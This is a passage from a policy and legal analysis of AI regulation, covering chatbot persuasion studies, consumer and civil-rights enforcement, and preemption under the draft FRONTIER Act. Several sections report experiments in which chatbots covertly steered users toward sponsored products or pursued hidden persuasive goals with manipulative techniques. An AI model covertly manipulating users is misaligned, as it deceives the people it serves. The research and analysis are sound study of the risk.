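Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the chatbot versions that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the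 extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A safety test that measured only opinions could therefore miss a model's ability to get existing supporters to act.

### How far the results carry over to real politics

Most of the effect fades, though some of it can last for months.

| Experiment | What it measured | Time to follow-up | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science*, 2025 (GPT-4o) | Opinions on policy | One month | 36 to 42 per cent |
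| *Nature*, 2025 | Preference between candidates | One month | About a third |
| AI against experts, 2026 | Opinions on policy | Five to ten months | 14 per cent (1.9 points of 12.9) |
| AI against canvassers, 2026 | Donations to charity | About four and a half months | None detectable |

The experiments also guaranteed an audience by paying people to take part. In a real campaign, voters can ignore a text message or hear the other side's case an hour later. If a campaign's chatbot talked to 5 per cent of the electorate and was as persuasive as those in the 2026 contest, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points at first, and 0.1 points of that would remain some months later. The initial shift could matter in the last week of a very close race but would otherwise be hard to notice.

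Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The results are therefore weak evidence about an assistant with a hidden preference, which might have more influence because users trust it, or less because it has to be subtle. They also don't show what happens when someone consults the same assistant every week for a year. Repeated conversations might sustain the persuasive effect, and they are the biggest difference between a popular assistant and a campaign's text message.

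There is strong evidence that conversation with a chatbot can change opinions and prompt small political acts, but no comparable evidence that a chatbot has changed the result of an election.

### Two cases under consumer law

Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone lost money.

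A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. State consumer laws vary, but Brennen and colleagues note that they typically cover "trade or commerce" and respond only after harm happens.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search page, which placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one. Of those using a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one, and only about 22 per cent of users noticed any bias.

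A company that did this to real customers would probably be deceiving them, because shoppers care whether a recommendation is paid for. Whether the practice was also unfair depends more on the facts. Suppose an assistant secretly steered a million kettle buyers, and 39 per cent of them paid $15 more than they otherwise would have for an equally good kettle. They would lose nearly $6 million in total, and the FTC can count small losses to many people as substantial. Few of them could have avoided a loss they didn't notice. The company might say that sponsorship kept the assistant free, but it could have sold sponsorship openly.

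If the sponsored kettles cost the same and worked as well as the others, injury to buyers would be hard to show, so the unfairness claim might fail while the deception claim survived. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, those the chatbot had steered kept the book about as often as everyone else.

Disclosure could also defeat the deception claim without ending the persuasion. When the researchers warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 per cent still chose one, and the fall was not statistically significant.

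Suppose a developer adjusts its free assistant to favour one Senate candidate when users ask about the election, but the assistant makes only true statements. If the developer had advertised the assistant as politically neutral, the FTC could call that a deceptive claim about a product. If it had made no such claim, the FTC would have to make the plausible but new argument that failing to disclose the adjustment misled users about something important to their choice of assistant. The FTC would find it even harder to act against a campaign that ran its own chatbot, because the campaign sells nothing and the FTC has little authority over nonprofit bodies.

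The unfairness claim fails on its first element, substantial injury to consumers. The users have lost no money, their health is unharmed, and they may be content with their new opinions. Much of the harm is societal in Smuha's sense, whereas the statute requires injury to consumers. The FTC could not make up for the missing injury by citing the importance of fair elections, because Congress has barred it from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

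The second element would be easy to meet, because users cannot avoid influence they do not notice and other voters cannot avoid it at all. But the third would require a federal agency to decide whether the public was better off for having heard one candidate's case, and courts would be very reluctant to allow that. Even a good claim would need an agency willing to bring it, and the FTC has reduced its enforcement.

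Election law covers a few specific practices. Brennen and colleagues count about a dozen states that make it a crime to knowingly spread false information about when, where or how to vote. Such a law could apply to a campaign that programmed a chatbot to give the wrong date, but not to an assistant that gave it by mistake. California also forbids passing off a bot as a person to influence a vote or a sale, but that law doesn't limit how persuasively a bot that identifies itself can argue for a candidate.

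American law therefore probably has a rule gap for a developer that quietly favours a candidate without lying. But consumer law covers hidden advertising, so premise 3 of the narrow position is much stronger for commercial manipulation than for political manipulation.

### What developers do voluntarily

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion as one of four kinds of risk to track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and focused it on severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

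OpenAI's approach resembles the narrow position, applied within one company. OpenAI moved manipulation out of the process that could hold back a release, though it did not call manipulation harmless. The ban on campaigning does restrain customers, but it does not require OpenAI to measure how far its own assistant shifts opinions.

Google DeepMind went the other way. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the equivalent policy, to cover models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. The threshold still refers to harm on a severe scale, so it does not cover every manipulative answer. (The EU's code of practice also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.)

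Akbulut and colleagues describe the company's test of Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider questions about public policy, investment or health supplements. Some read static cards that favoured one side. Others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal and, in some cases, instructions to use manipulative techniques. The researchers measured changes in belief and in willingness to act, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. For the policy conversations, they also counted replies that used any of eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt.

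The model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of its replies on policy when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. The version told to manipulate was not significantly more persuasive on policy than the version with only a hidden goal, though it did better on one measure of belief in the investment task. On health, the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries.

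A regulator would have to decide whether to limit manipulative techniques or changes in people's minds. Counting techniques would poorly predict how many people change their minds, while measuring changed minds would not distinguish a good argument from a guilt trip. Still, the study weakens the first premise of the narrow position, that developers can test for catastrophic capabilities before release but not for other harms. Google DeepMind tested for manipulation with ordinary experimental methods and published the materials so that others could too.

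The two companies' choices also show the limits of relying on voluntary policies. SB 53 requires a framework only for catastrophic risk, so a court might well decide that a chapter on manipulation was optional and that the company could drop it at any time.

### Free speech and disclosure

Any American law on persuasion must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects political speech most strongly and generally protects even false speech. Brennen and colleagues report that a judge blocked California's ban on election deepfakes in 2024 after finding that it stifled democratic debate. A ban on "manipulative" political answers would be easier to challenge, because officials would have to separate manipulation from forceful argument and might do so in their own party's favour. Supporters of regulation reply that a duty to test a model and publish the results doesn't restrict what the model can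 say. Disclosure is also a lighter burden than a ban, and the Supreme Court has upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves. The supporters' argument is strongest when the published results are factual, such as how far a model moved opinions in a specified test.

Disclosing a chatbot's instructions can reduce its persuasive effect more than labelling its content as AI-generated. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide its aim. Without any notice, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points. Prominently labelling the content as AI-generated made no meaningful difference, since nearly everyone already knew. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its aim and the order to conceal it, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

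The researchers chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. They also tested only a single conversation, and people might learn to ignore the longer notice over time. The notice works only if whoever runs the chatbot tells the truth, which a covert influence operation would not do. But the result suggests that laws requiring a chatbot to identify itself as AI will do little to make it less persuasive.

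A campaign could disclose the instructions it wrote for its own chatbot, but the developer would have to disclose those for a general assistant. Even that might not be enough, because a political preference can also arise in training, without any instruction, and someone would have to test the model to find it.

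## The withdrawal of US federal agencies from civil rights and consumer enforcement

The FTC could probably stop a company from secretly steering shoppers towards sponsored products, but only if it chose to bring a case. The narrow position leaves discrimination and deception to other laws. Agencies do much of the enforcement of those laws, so the position depends on many such choices. Since January 2025, federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate-impact liability, which requires no proof of intent. They still pursue intentional discrimination and false advertising.

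### The April 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in a later rule, Department of Justice, 2025). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order requires all agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include such liability, and requires the administration to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on it.

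A president cannot repeal a statute by order. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an employer whose hiring software has unjustified effects on women still breaks the law. But a president can influence which cases agencies bring and which of their own rules they keep, with results that differ from one law to another.

| Status in early December 2026 | Law | Who can still use it |
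|---|---|---|
| Repealed | Justice Department rules on disparate impact by recipients of its grants | Nobody |
| Repealed, but under challenge in court | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule on disparate impact in lending | Borrowers and states can argue that the statute still forbids it |
| Unchanged, but the federal agency has stopped enforcing it | Title VII's ban on disparate impact in employment | Workers and applicants, through private suits |
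| Still enforced | Federal bans on intentional discrimination in jobs and credit | Federal agencies and private plaintiffs |
| Still enforced | The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices | The FTC; states have similar laws of their own |

### Rules that agencies have repealed

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include many police forces, hospitals and universities. The Supreme Court has read the statute to cover only intentional discrimination, but the Justice Department's rules also barred its grant recipients from using methods with a discriminatory effect. The department repealed those provisions on December 10, 2025. It did not invite public comment first, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. The Department of Transportation has made the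 same change to its rules.

Suppose a police force with a Justice Department grant buys AI software that wrongly flags Black residents as suspects twice as often as white ones. Under the old rules, the Justice Department could have investigated and threatened to withdraw the grant even if nobody intended the disparity. Residents cannot take over that enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs could not sue under those rules.

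The change in lending law is less final. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a new version saying that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims. It took effect on July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

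Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Housing and community groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington in May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

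A borrower can still sue a lender under the act and argue that the CFPB has misread it. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, because of the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. The Justice Department cites that decision against the old Title VI rules, but it also means that the CFPB's new reading does not bind judges. However, the act lacks the wording on which courts usually base disparate-impact liability, and Consumer Finance Monitor says the Supreme Court may well rule that the act does not allow such liability. The act also protects lenders that follow the CFPB's rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes those rules down. A lender could argue that this protection covers any disparity its software caused while the 2026 rule was in force.

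The bureau had changed its practice before the rule took effect. It told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Such evidence might be a manager's email saying he doesn't want Hispanic customers, but a model that scores borrowers doesn't produce evidence of that kind.

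The administration has also tried to shrink the bureau. In June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked it from firing nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September a judge held that an attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, and two other judges had ruled similarly. These decisions protect the bureau's staff and money but do not require it to bring any particular kind of case. Another lending regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has also removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

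### The job discrimination law that the EEOC stopped enforcing

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could not repeal Title VII's ban on disparate impact, but it could stop enforcing it. A September 15, 2025 memo told staff to close all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of that month, with limited exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) adds that staff had until October 31 to send each worker a "right to sue" letter. A worker who receives one has 90 days to file a lawsuit.

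The withdrawal is a large change for an applicant whom software has rejected. The EEOC can demand an employer's records, compare the interview rates of men and women, and sue at public expense. An applicant with only a right-to-sue letter must find a lawyer within three months and persuade that lawyer to pay for a statistician before either of them has seen the data. Many employers also make workers or applicants agree to private arbitration, which can keep an applicant out of court but does not bind the EEOC.

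Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC for closing her charge that delivery targets left no time for toilet breaks and that this was harder on women than on men. A federal judge dismissed her suit on November 25, 2025, finding that the closure had caused her no injury that a court could recognise, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker’s Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025). In June 2026 another judge dismissed a challenge to the EEOC's retreat from transgender discrimination cases, holding that courts cannot review such discretionary decisions. These are trial court rulings, but they suggest that workers will struggle to force the agency to act. Cross can still sue Amazon, since private claims of disparate impact remain possible, as Gold notes in *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over EEOC’s Dismissal of Disparate Impact Claims*.

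In January 2025 the EEOC also took down its guidance on AI in hiring, including a 2023 document that explained how to check software for disparate impact and warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The best-known guidelines of this kind date from 1978 and contain the four-fifths comparison of selection rates.

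Guidance does not create legal duties, so withdrawing it does not make a biased tool lawful. The loss of expert staff may matter more. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, who are critical to cases about unintentional discrimination by AI. A future administration could cancel the 2025 memo in a day, but it would need much longer to replace those experts.

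The EEOC still litigates. The law firm Littler counted about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 30, 2026, similar to the year before, though the longer-term trend is downward.

### Which AI cases the FTC still brings

The FTC's treatment of Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant, is the clearest sign of the agency's new approach. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of offering a tool that could produce large numbers of fake customer reviews. Rytr settled, and the resulting December 2024 order banned it from selling any AI service for writing reviews. The FTC cancelled that order on December 22, 2025. This was its first action under the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The plan had directed the agency to review past orders and undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

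The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gave legal reasons. A company can be liable for supplying others with the means to deceive, and the agency described three situations in which it and the courts have accepted this theory, none of which matched Rytr's case. The company may supply the deceptive marketing material itself, sell an inherently deceptive product, or know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint said that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of it. The agency reasoned that the original theory would also have condemned makers of pencils and printers.

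That is a serious objection to the original case, regardless of the Action Plan's merits. It also limits how far consumer law can reach frontier developers. A general-purpose model has honest uses, so it is not inherently deceptive, and its developer seldom writes its customers' advertising. If a customer uses the model to deceive people, the FTC would usually have to show that the developer knew or had reason to know. A developer that monitors its customers closely is more likely to acquire that knowledge than one that does not.

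The FTC promised to keep acting against companies that use AI to break the law or that lie about what their AI can do. Its example was an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". That order dates from January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration, so it is weak evidence of current policy.

Later cases are better evidence. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, although tests on general content had found 53 per cent accuracy. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold software for automated sales calls, over promises about earnings and refunds. Federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, in April 2025 with deceiving investors by presenting work done by people as automated. All three cases concern alleged lies about a company's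 own product or business, so their support for the narrow position's claim that old laws apply to AI is limited to deception.

### What a state can do

The executive order does not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or state civil rights agencies. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday continues without the EEOC's help, and California's Civil Rights Department can still act under state law. A Massachusetts case from July 2025 shows how a state can use older laws against biased software.

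Earnest Operations, a student loan company, used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. One input was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's borrowers default on their loans. Suppose two applicants have the same income and credit history, but 4 per cent of borrowers from the first applicant's college default and 12 per cent from the second's. A model that uses this rate will treat the second applicant as riskier because more of the college's other borrowers defaulted. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the model will penalise them more often, even if race is not an input.

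The state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, alleged that this had happened, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). She also alleged that Earnest had:

- never tested its models for disparate impact;
- trained them on arbitrary human decisions;
- automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status;
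- sent rejected applicants inaccurate explanations.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI, and report regularly to the attorney general. The settlement was an assurance of discontinuance, a formal promise that DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) describes as a substitute for a court order. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

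The case shows what a public enforcer can add to private suits. A rejected borrower would have struggled to discover that her college's default rate had counted against her, but the attorney general's office could investigate the model. The settlement also changed the model, which a payment to one borrower would not have done.

But the Massachusetts case against Earnest relied on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act as well as the state's consumer protection act, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*. Now that the CFPB's rule has taken effect, a similar case would have to rely more on state law, and some attorneys general may have weaker statutes or less interest in such cases. The executive order also told the US attorney general to consider whether federal law displaces state rules on disparate impact. Earnest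 was a lender answering for its own lending decisions, so the settlement offers little guidance on whether a state could act against a frontier developer whose model a lender had bought.

### The administration's reasons

The Justice Department argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations into the discrimination it is meant to prevent. An organisation may not know that its methods have unequal effects, so to protect itself it has to analyse its results by race. If it finds a disparity, the safest response may be to adjust its decisions until its results look balanced. It would then be treating individuals differently because of race, which the Constitution forbids governments to do without an exceptionally strong justification. The department also cites compliance costs and says that the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes.

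Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, answers that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects people of every race. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she describes a trucking company that rejected women, many of whom had already driven trucks successfully, because of a test it could not show was related to the job. The EEOC won relief for the women in 2021. An employer can drop a useless test without favouring anyone, and may get better drivers as a result.

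Burrows's answer works well for much hiring software. A vendor can remove a penalty for gaps in work history without treating women differently from men. The Justice Department's concern is stronger where the easiest correction is to add points for one race, but Title VII already bars employers from doing that with employment tests.

The administration's legal argument is also stronger for some statutes than for others. It is strongest for Title VI, whose text the Supreme Court has read to prohibit only intentional discrimination, and weakest for Title VII, because Congress expressly included disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act falls between them, so the outcome of the two pending lawsuits is hard to predict.

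### Whether a wider catastrophe statute would help

The narrow position's third premise is that existing law already covers the other harms. The federal retreat weakens this premise because the main federal enforcers no longer act against unintentional discrimination. Private plaintiffs and some states still do, but they have fewer powers or cover a smaller area.

Defenders can reply that the way to fix an enforcement gap is to strengthen enforcement. If Congress added a duty on bias to the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, who belongs to the same administration, would help enforce it. Officials who object to disparate impact under Title VII would be unlikely to pursue it under a new act. They might even use the duty to prosecute bias in favour of Black candidates and women, which is the bias some models showed in the 2025 hiring experiment with realistic prompts, while ignoring bias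 against the same groups. They could also accuse a developer of discrimination for adjusting its model to equalise results. Congress could address the gap more directly by letting state attorneys general enforce more federal law, giving workers longer than 90 days to sue, or funding the lost statisticians.

This reply is convincing for a federal statute that relies on federal officials. It is much less convincing as an argument against widening SB 53, because California's Attorney General enforces that act and the April 2025 order does not bind him. It also leaves out duties that help other enforcers. If a developer had to publish how its model scored otherwise identical résumés with different names, Mobley's lawyers or the Massachusetts attorney general could use the figures even if federal agencies ignored them. Someone would still have to punish a developer that published nothing, but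 that failure would be far easier to notice than a biased score.

Restoring the federal agencies would also not extend enforcement to the companies that train AI models. Even when the EEOC was actively pursuing disparate impact, it used its AI guidance to warn employers rather than those companies.

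## Whether a narrow federal statute would block other state laws

Federal agencies are doing less about unintended discrimination, so people harmed by it depend more on the states, and Congress can limit what states do. Congress chooses separately how much a statute regulates and how much state law it displaces. It could require developers to publish one page a year on biological weapons and, in the same act, forbid states to pass any law on AI models. No state could then make a developer test for bias, even though the act did not address bias.

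A moratorium that Representative Obernolte supported in 2025 went further. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), it would have blocked all state laws aimed specifically at AI and put essentially nothing in their place. The privacy group EPIC objects to a pending federal privacy bill on similar grounds. Its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* argues that a weak federal privacy law with broad preemption is worse than none. The bill also matters to the narrow position because that position relies partly on state privacy laws.

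A federal catastrophe statute could avoid blocking other state laws by displacing only state catastrophe laws. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls this one-to-one preemption and thinks it is a reasonable compromise. The two federal drafts of 2026 differ mainly in how close they come to this approach.

### The June draft

Obernolte and Representative Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Its duties on frontier developers resembled SB 53's but added outside auditing. The draft would also have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development included everything a developer does to a model before deployment, such as choosing training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds. The draft exempted generally applicable laws, as well as rules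 on "post-deployment activities".

Some commentators thought the June draft would displace only the California, New York and Illinois catastrophe laws. Bullock thought courts would probably look at a law's effect as well as its wording. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which involved a federal law that barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs treated in ways it considered inhumane. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it in effect regulated how they operated. By the same logic, a state could not avoid preemption by the June draft by regulating the sale of a chatbot if the seller could comply only by retraining the model.

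On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions and AB 2013, the state's law on training data. Trahan's office agreed about AB 2013 in a document that Roll Call quotes. Bullock was unsure whether the draft would have displaced state chatbot laws. He worried more about laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as models became more capable.

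### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, replaced the ban on regulating development with a list of three subjects. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, they are:

- a developer's disclosures about catastrophic risks, including its methods for managing them and its test results;
- audits and other outside assessments of how a developer handles those risks;
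- a developer's reports to government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, and about other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm.

States could not adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these subjects. "New" more likely means obligations beyond those in the federal act than obligations enacted after it. The clause bars enforcement as well as adoption, and the sponsors' summary names the three state catastrophe laws as its targets, so it would probably block laws already in force, such as SB 53.

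| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model | Add developer duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| State catastrophe laws | Displaced | Displaced |
| California's training-data law | Displaced | Probably unaffected |
| Chatbot laws for minors | Uncertain | Preserved |
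| Duty to test for hiring bias before release | Probably displaced | Probably unaffected, but disputable |

Even within catastrophic risk, the bill would preempt more than it regulates. Only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A frontier developer that had spent $600 million would not have to do either under federal law, and no state could require it to.

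Section 9 also creates a timing mismatch because it contains no delay, while the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year after enactment at the earliest. California might lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework duty months before the federal one applied. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection of reactions published by Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

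Section 9 also lists four kinds of state law that it would not block. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, protect minors from harm by AI systems, and set rules for their own agencies' purchase and use of AI. They could also regulate how deployers and users employ AI, including through civil rights, consumer protection and privacy law, but only if the state law imposes no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release".

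The exception for minors has no such condition. Adam's Law, which makes chatbot operators assess risks to children before release, should therefore survive.

### Two readings of the proviso

On the first reading, the proviso limits only its own exception. A state law that places duties on developers loses that exception's protection but is not automatically invalid. A court must still decide whether the law falls within one of the three listed subjects, and if it does not, the state can enforce it.

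On the second reading, the proviso is evidence that Congress meant to keep states from regulating developers' training and evaluation altogether. The proviso lets states regulate deployers only if they leave training and evaluation alone, and on this view that condition would be pointless if states could regulate those activities anyway. The result would resemble the June draft's ban on regulating development, but without the three-year limit.

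The first reading fits the text better. The sentence that bars state laws mentions only the three subjects, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes preemption as matching the functions the Act takes over. The proviso also has a use on this reading. Suppose a state allowed hospitals to use only models whose developers had published their tests for biological weapons risks. The law would nominally regulate hospitals, but it would pressure developers to disclose information on one of the three subjects. Without the proviso, the exception for deployer rules might protect that law from preemption.

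A developer could still sue based on the second reading, and a court might suspend the state law while it considered the case. Congress could prevent most of that uncertainty by adding one sentence providing that a law outside the exceptions is invalid only if it concerns a listed subject.

### A state duty to test for hiring bias

Suppose Illinois required developers of general-purpose models to run the name-swapping test on 10,000 pairs of résumés before each release and publish the difference in average scores between groups.

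Publishing the score would not be a disclosure about catastrophic risk, because the bill's definition of that risk excludes hiring bias. The same would be true if an outside laboratory ran the test, since the bill's audit category also covers only catastrophic risks. Publishing the score would not be incident reporting either. Illinois could therefore enforce its law under the first reading of the proviso.

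However, none of the exceptions would clearly protect the law. It targets AI developers, so it is not general, and it protects applicants of all ages. It also regulates evaluation, so it fails the proviso, and on the second reading the federal statute would block it for that reason. Illinois could avoid the dispute by requiring employers to run the test instead, but developers would then remain free to sell biased models.

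In this example, widening the federal definition could also displace more state law. If Congress added discrimination to "catastrophic risk" and changed nothing else, bias disclosures and bias audits would become listed subjects. Illinois could then no longer require them, even if the federal duty were weaker. To avoid this, supporters of the broad position would have to narrow the preemption clause at the same time.

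### A state duty to report adult self-harm

Suppose a state required developers to tell its health department within 72 hours of learning that their model had encouraged an adult to attempt suicide. One such attempt is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. It would not normally be a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act either, so the developer would have no federal duty to report it.

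The incident subject is nevertheless worded more broadly than the other two. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives the "material failure of a safety mitigation" as an example, without saying that the failure must involve catastrophic risk. If a chatbot encouraged suicide despite training meant to prevent this, that would seem to be such a failure. Congress used the word "catastrophic" throughout the other two subjects, so a court could infer that it left the word out here on purpose. The state then could not require a report of the chatbot incident, even though federal law would not require one either.

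The state would have a good answer, because courts often read a general phrase in light of the words around it, and the other examples in the same sentence are stolen model weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm. The next part of the clause covers "other events" bearing on catastrophic harm, which suggests that the first group also concerns catastrophe. The sponsors' summary describes all three subjects in terms of catastrophe. But the state would be relying on inference, whereas the word "catastrophic" settles the question for bias tests.

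The state's position could be much safer if the law imposed the duty on whoever operates the chatbot, as California's SB 243 does with its annual reports on crisis referrals. OpenAI both trains and operates ChatGPT, but a report about an event after release concerns deployment, so the exception for deployer rules should protect the requirement. If a small company ran a companion app on a frontier developer's model, the state could demand a report from the small company, but no exception would clearly protect a duty on the developer. If the user were 16 instead of 35, the exception for minors would probably cover duties on both companies.

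Two changes to the bill's wording would remove most of this problem. Congress could limit the incident subject to catastrophic risks, as the bill already does for the other two subjects, and add a definition of "catastrophic harm".

### Which draft the critics addressed

Much of the strongest criticism concerned the June draft. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, the advocacy group Public Citizen objected that the draft took power from the states while doing nothing about discrimination in jobs and housing, consumer fraud or AI companions. It doubted that Congress, which had been unable to pass privacy protections, would address these issues. Public Citizen later joined more than 130 groups in a letter against the draft, according to Demand Progress, which organised the letter.

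The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked Trahan in May to abandon the negotiations, before the draft appeared. In its June statement, *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), the group argued that companies would escape chatbot and civil rights laws by describing them as regulation of model development. Bullock's analysis gives some support to this concern in the case of laws that companies could satisfy only by changing a model. The concern has less basis for ordinary discrimination law, which the draft exempted as generally applicable. The group also published polls in which majorities in both sponsors' districts opposed weakening state AI laws, but these were conducted in May and so did not measure opinion on the published text.

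The Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for AI safety laws, changed its emphasis between drafts. In June its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that the draft did not justify preempting state safeguards. After the July bill came out, the group's policy manager, Caleb Knapp, called it the strongest federal frontier bill so far, though not perfect. In August, Knapp urged Congress not to let the fight over preemption derail a federal framework (*Congress needs an AI framework now*, 2026).

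According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, a release from Trahan's office, the sponsors spent seven weeks revising the bill in response to feedback and narrowed preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft and now supports the bill. Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful overall, called the revised version the best AI safety bill yet introduced anywhere.

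In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected to the preemption of state safeguards and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections might survive, since forbidding a company to punish an employee is not obviously a rule on disclosure, audits or incident reports.

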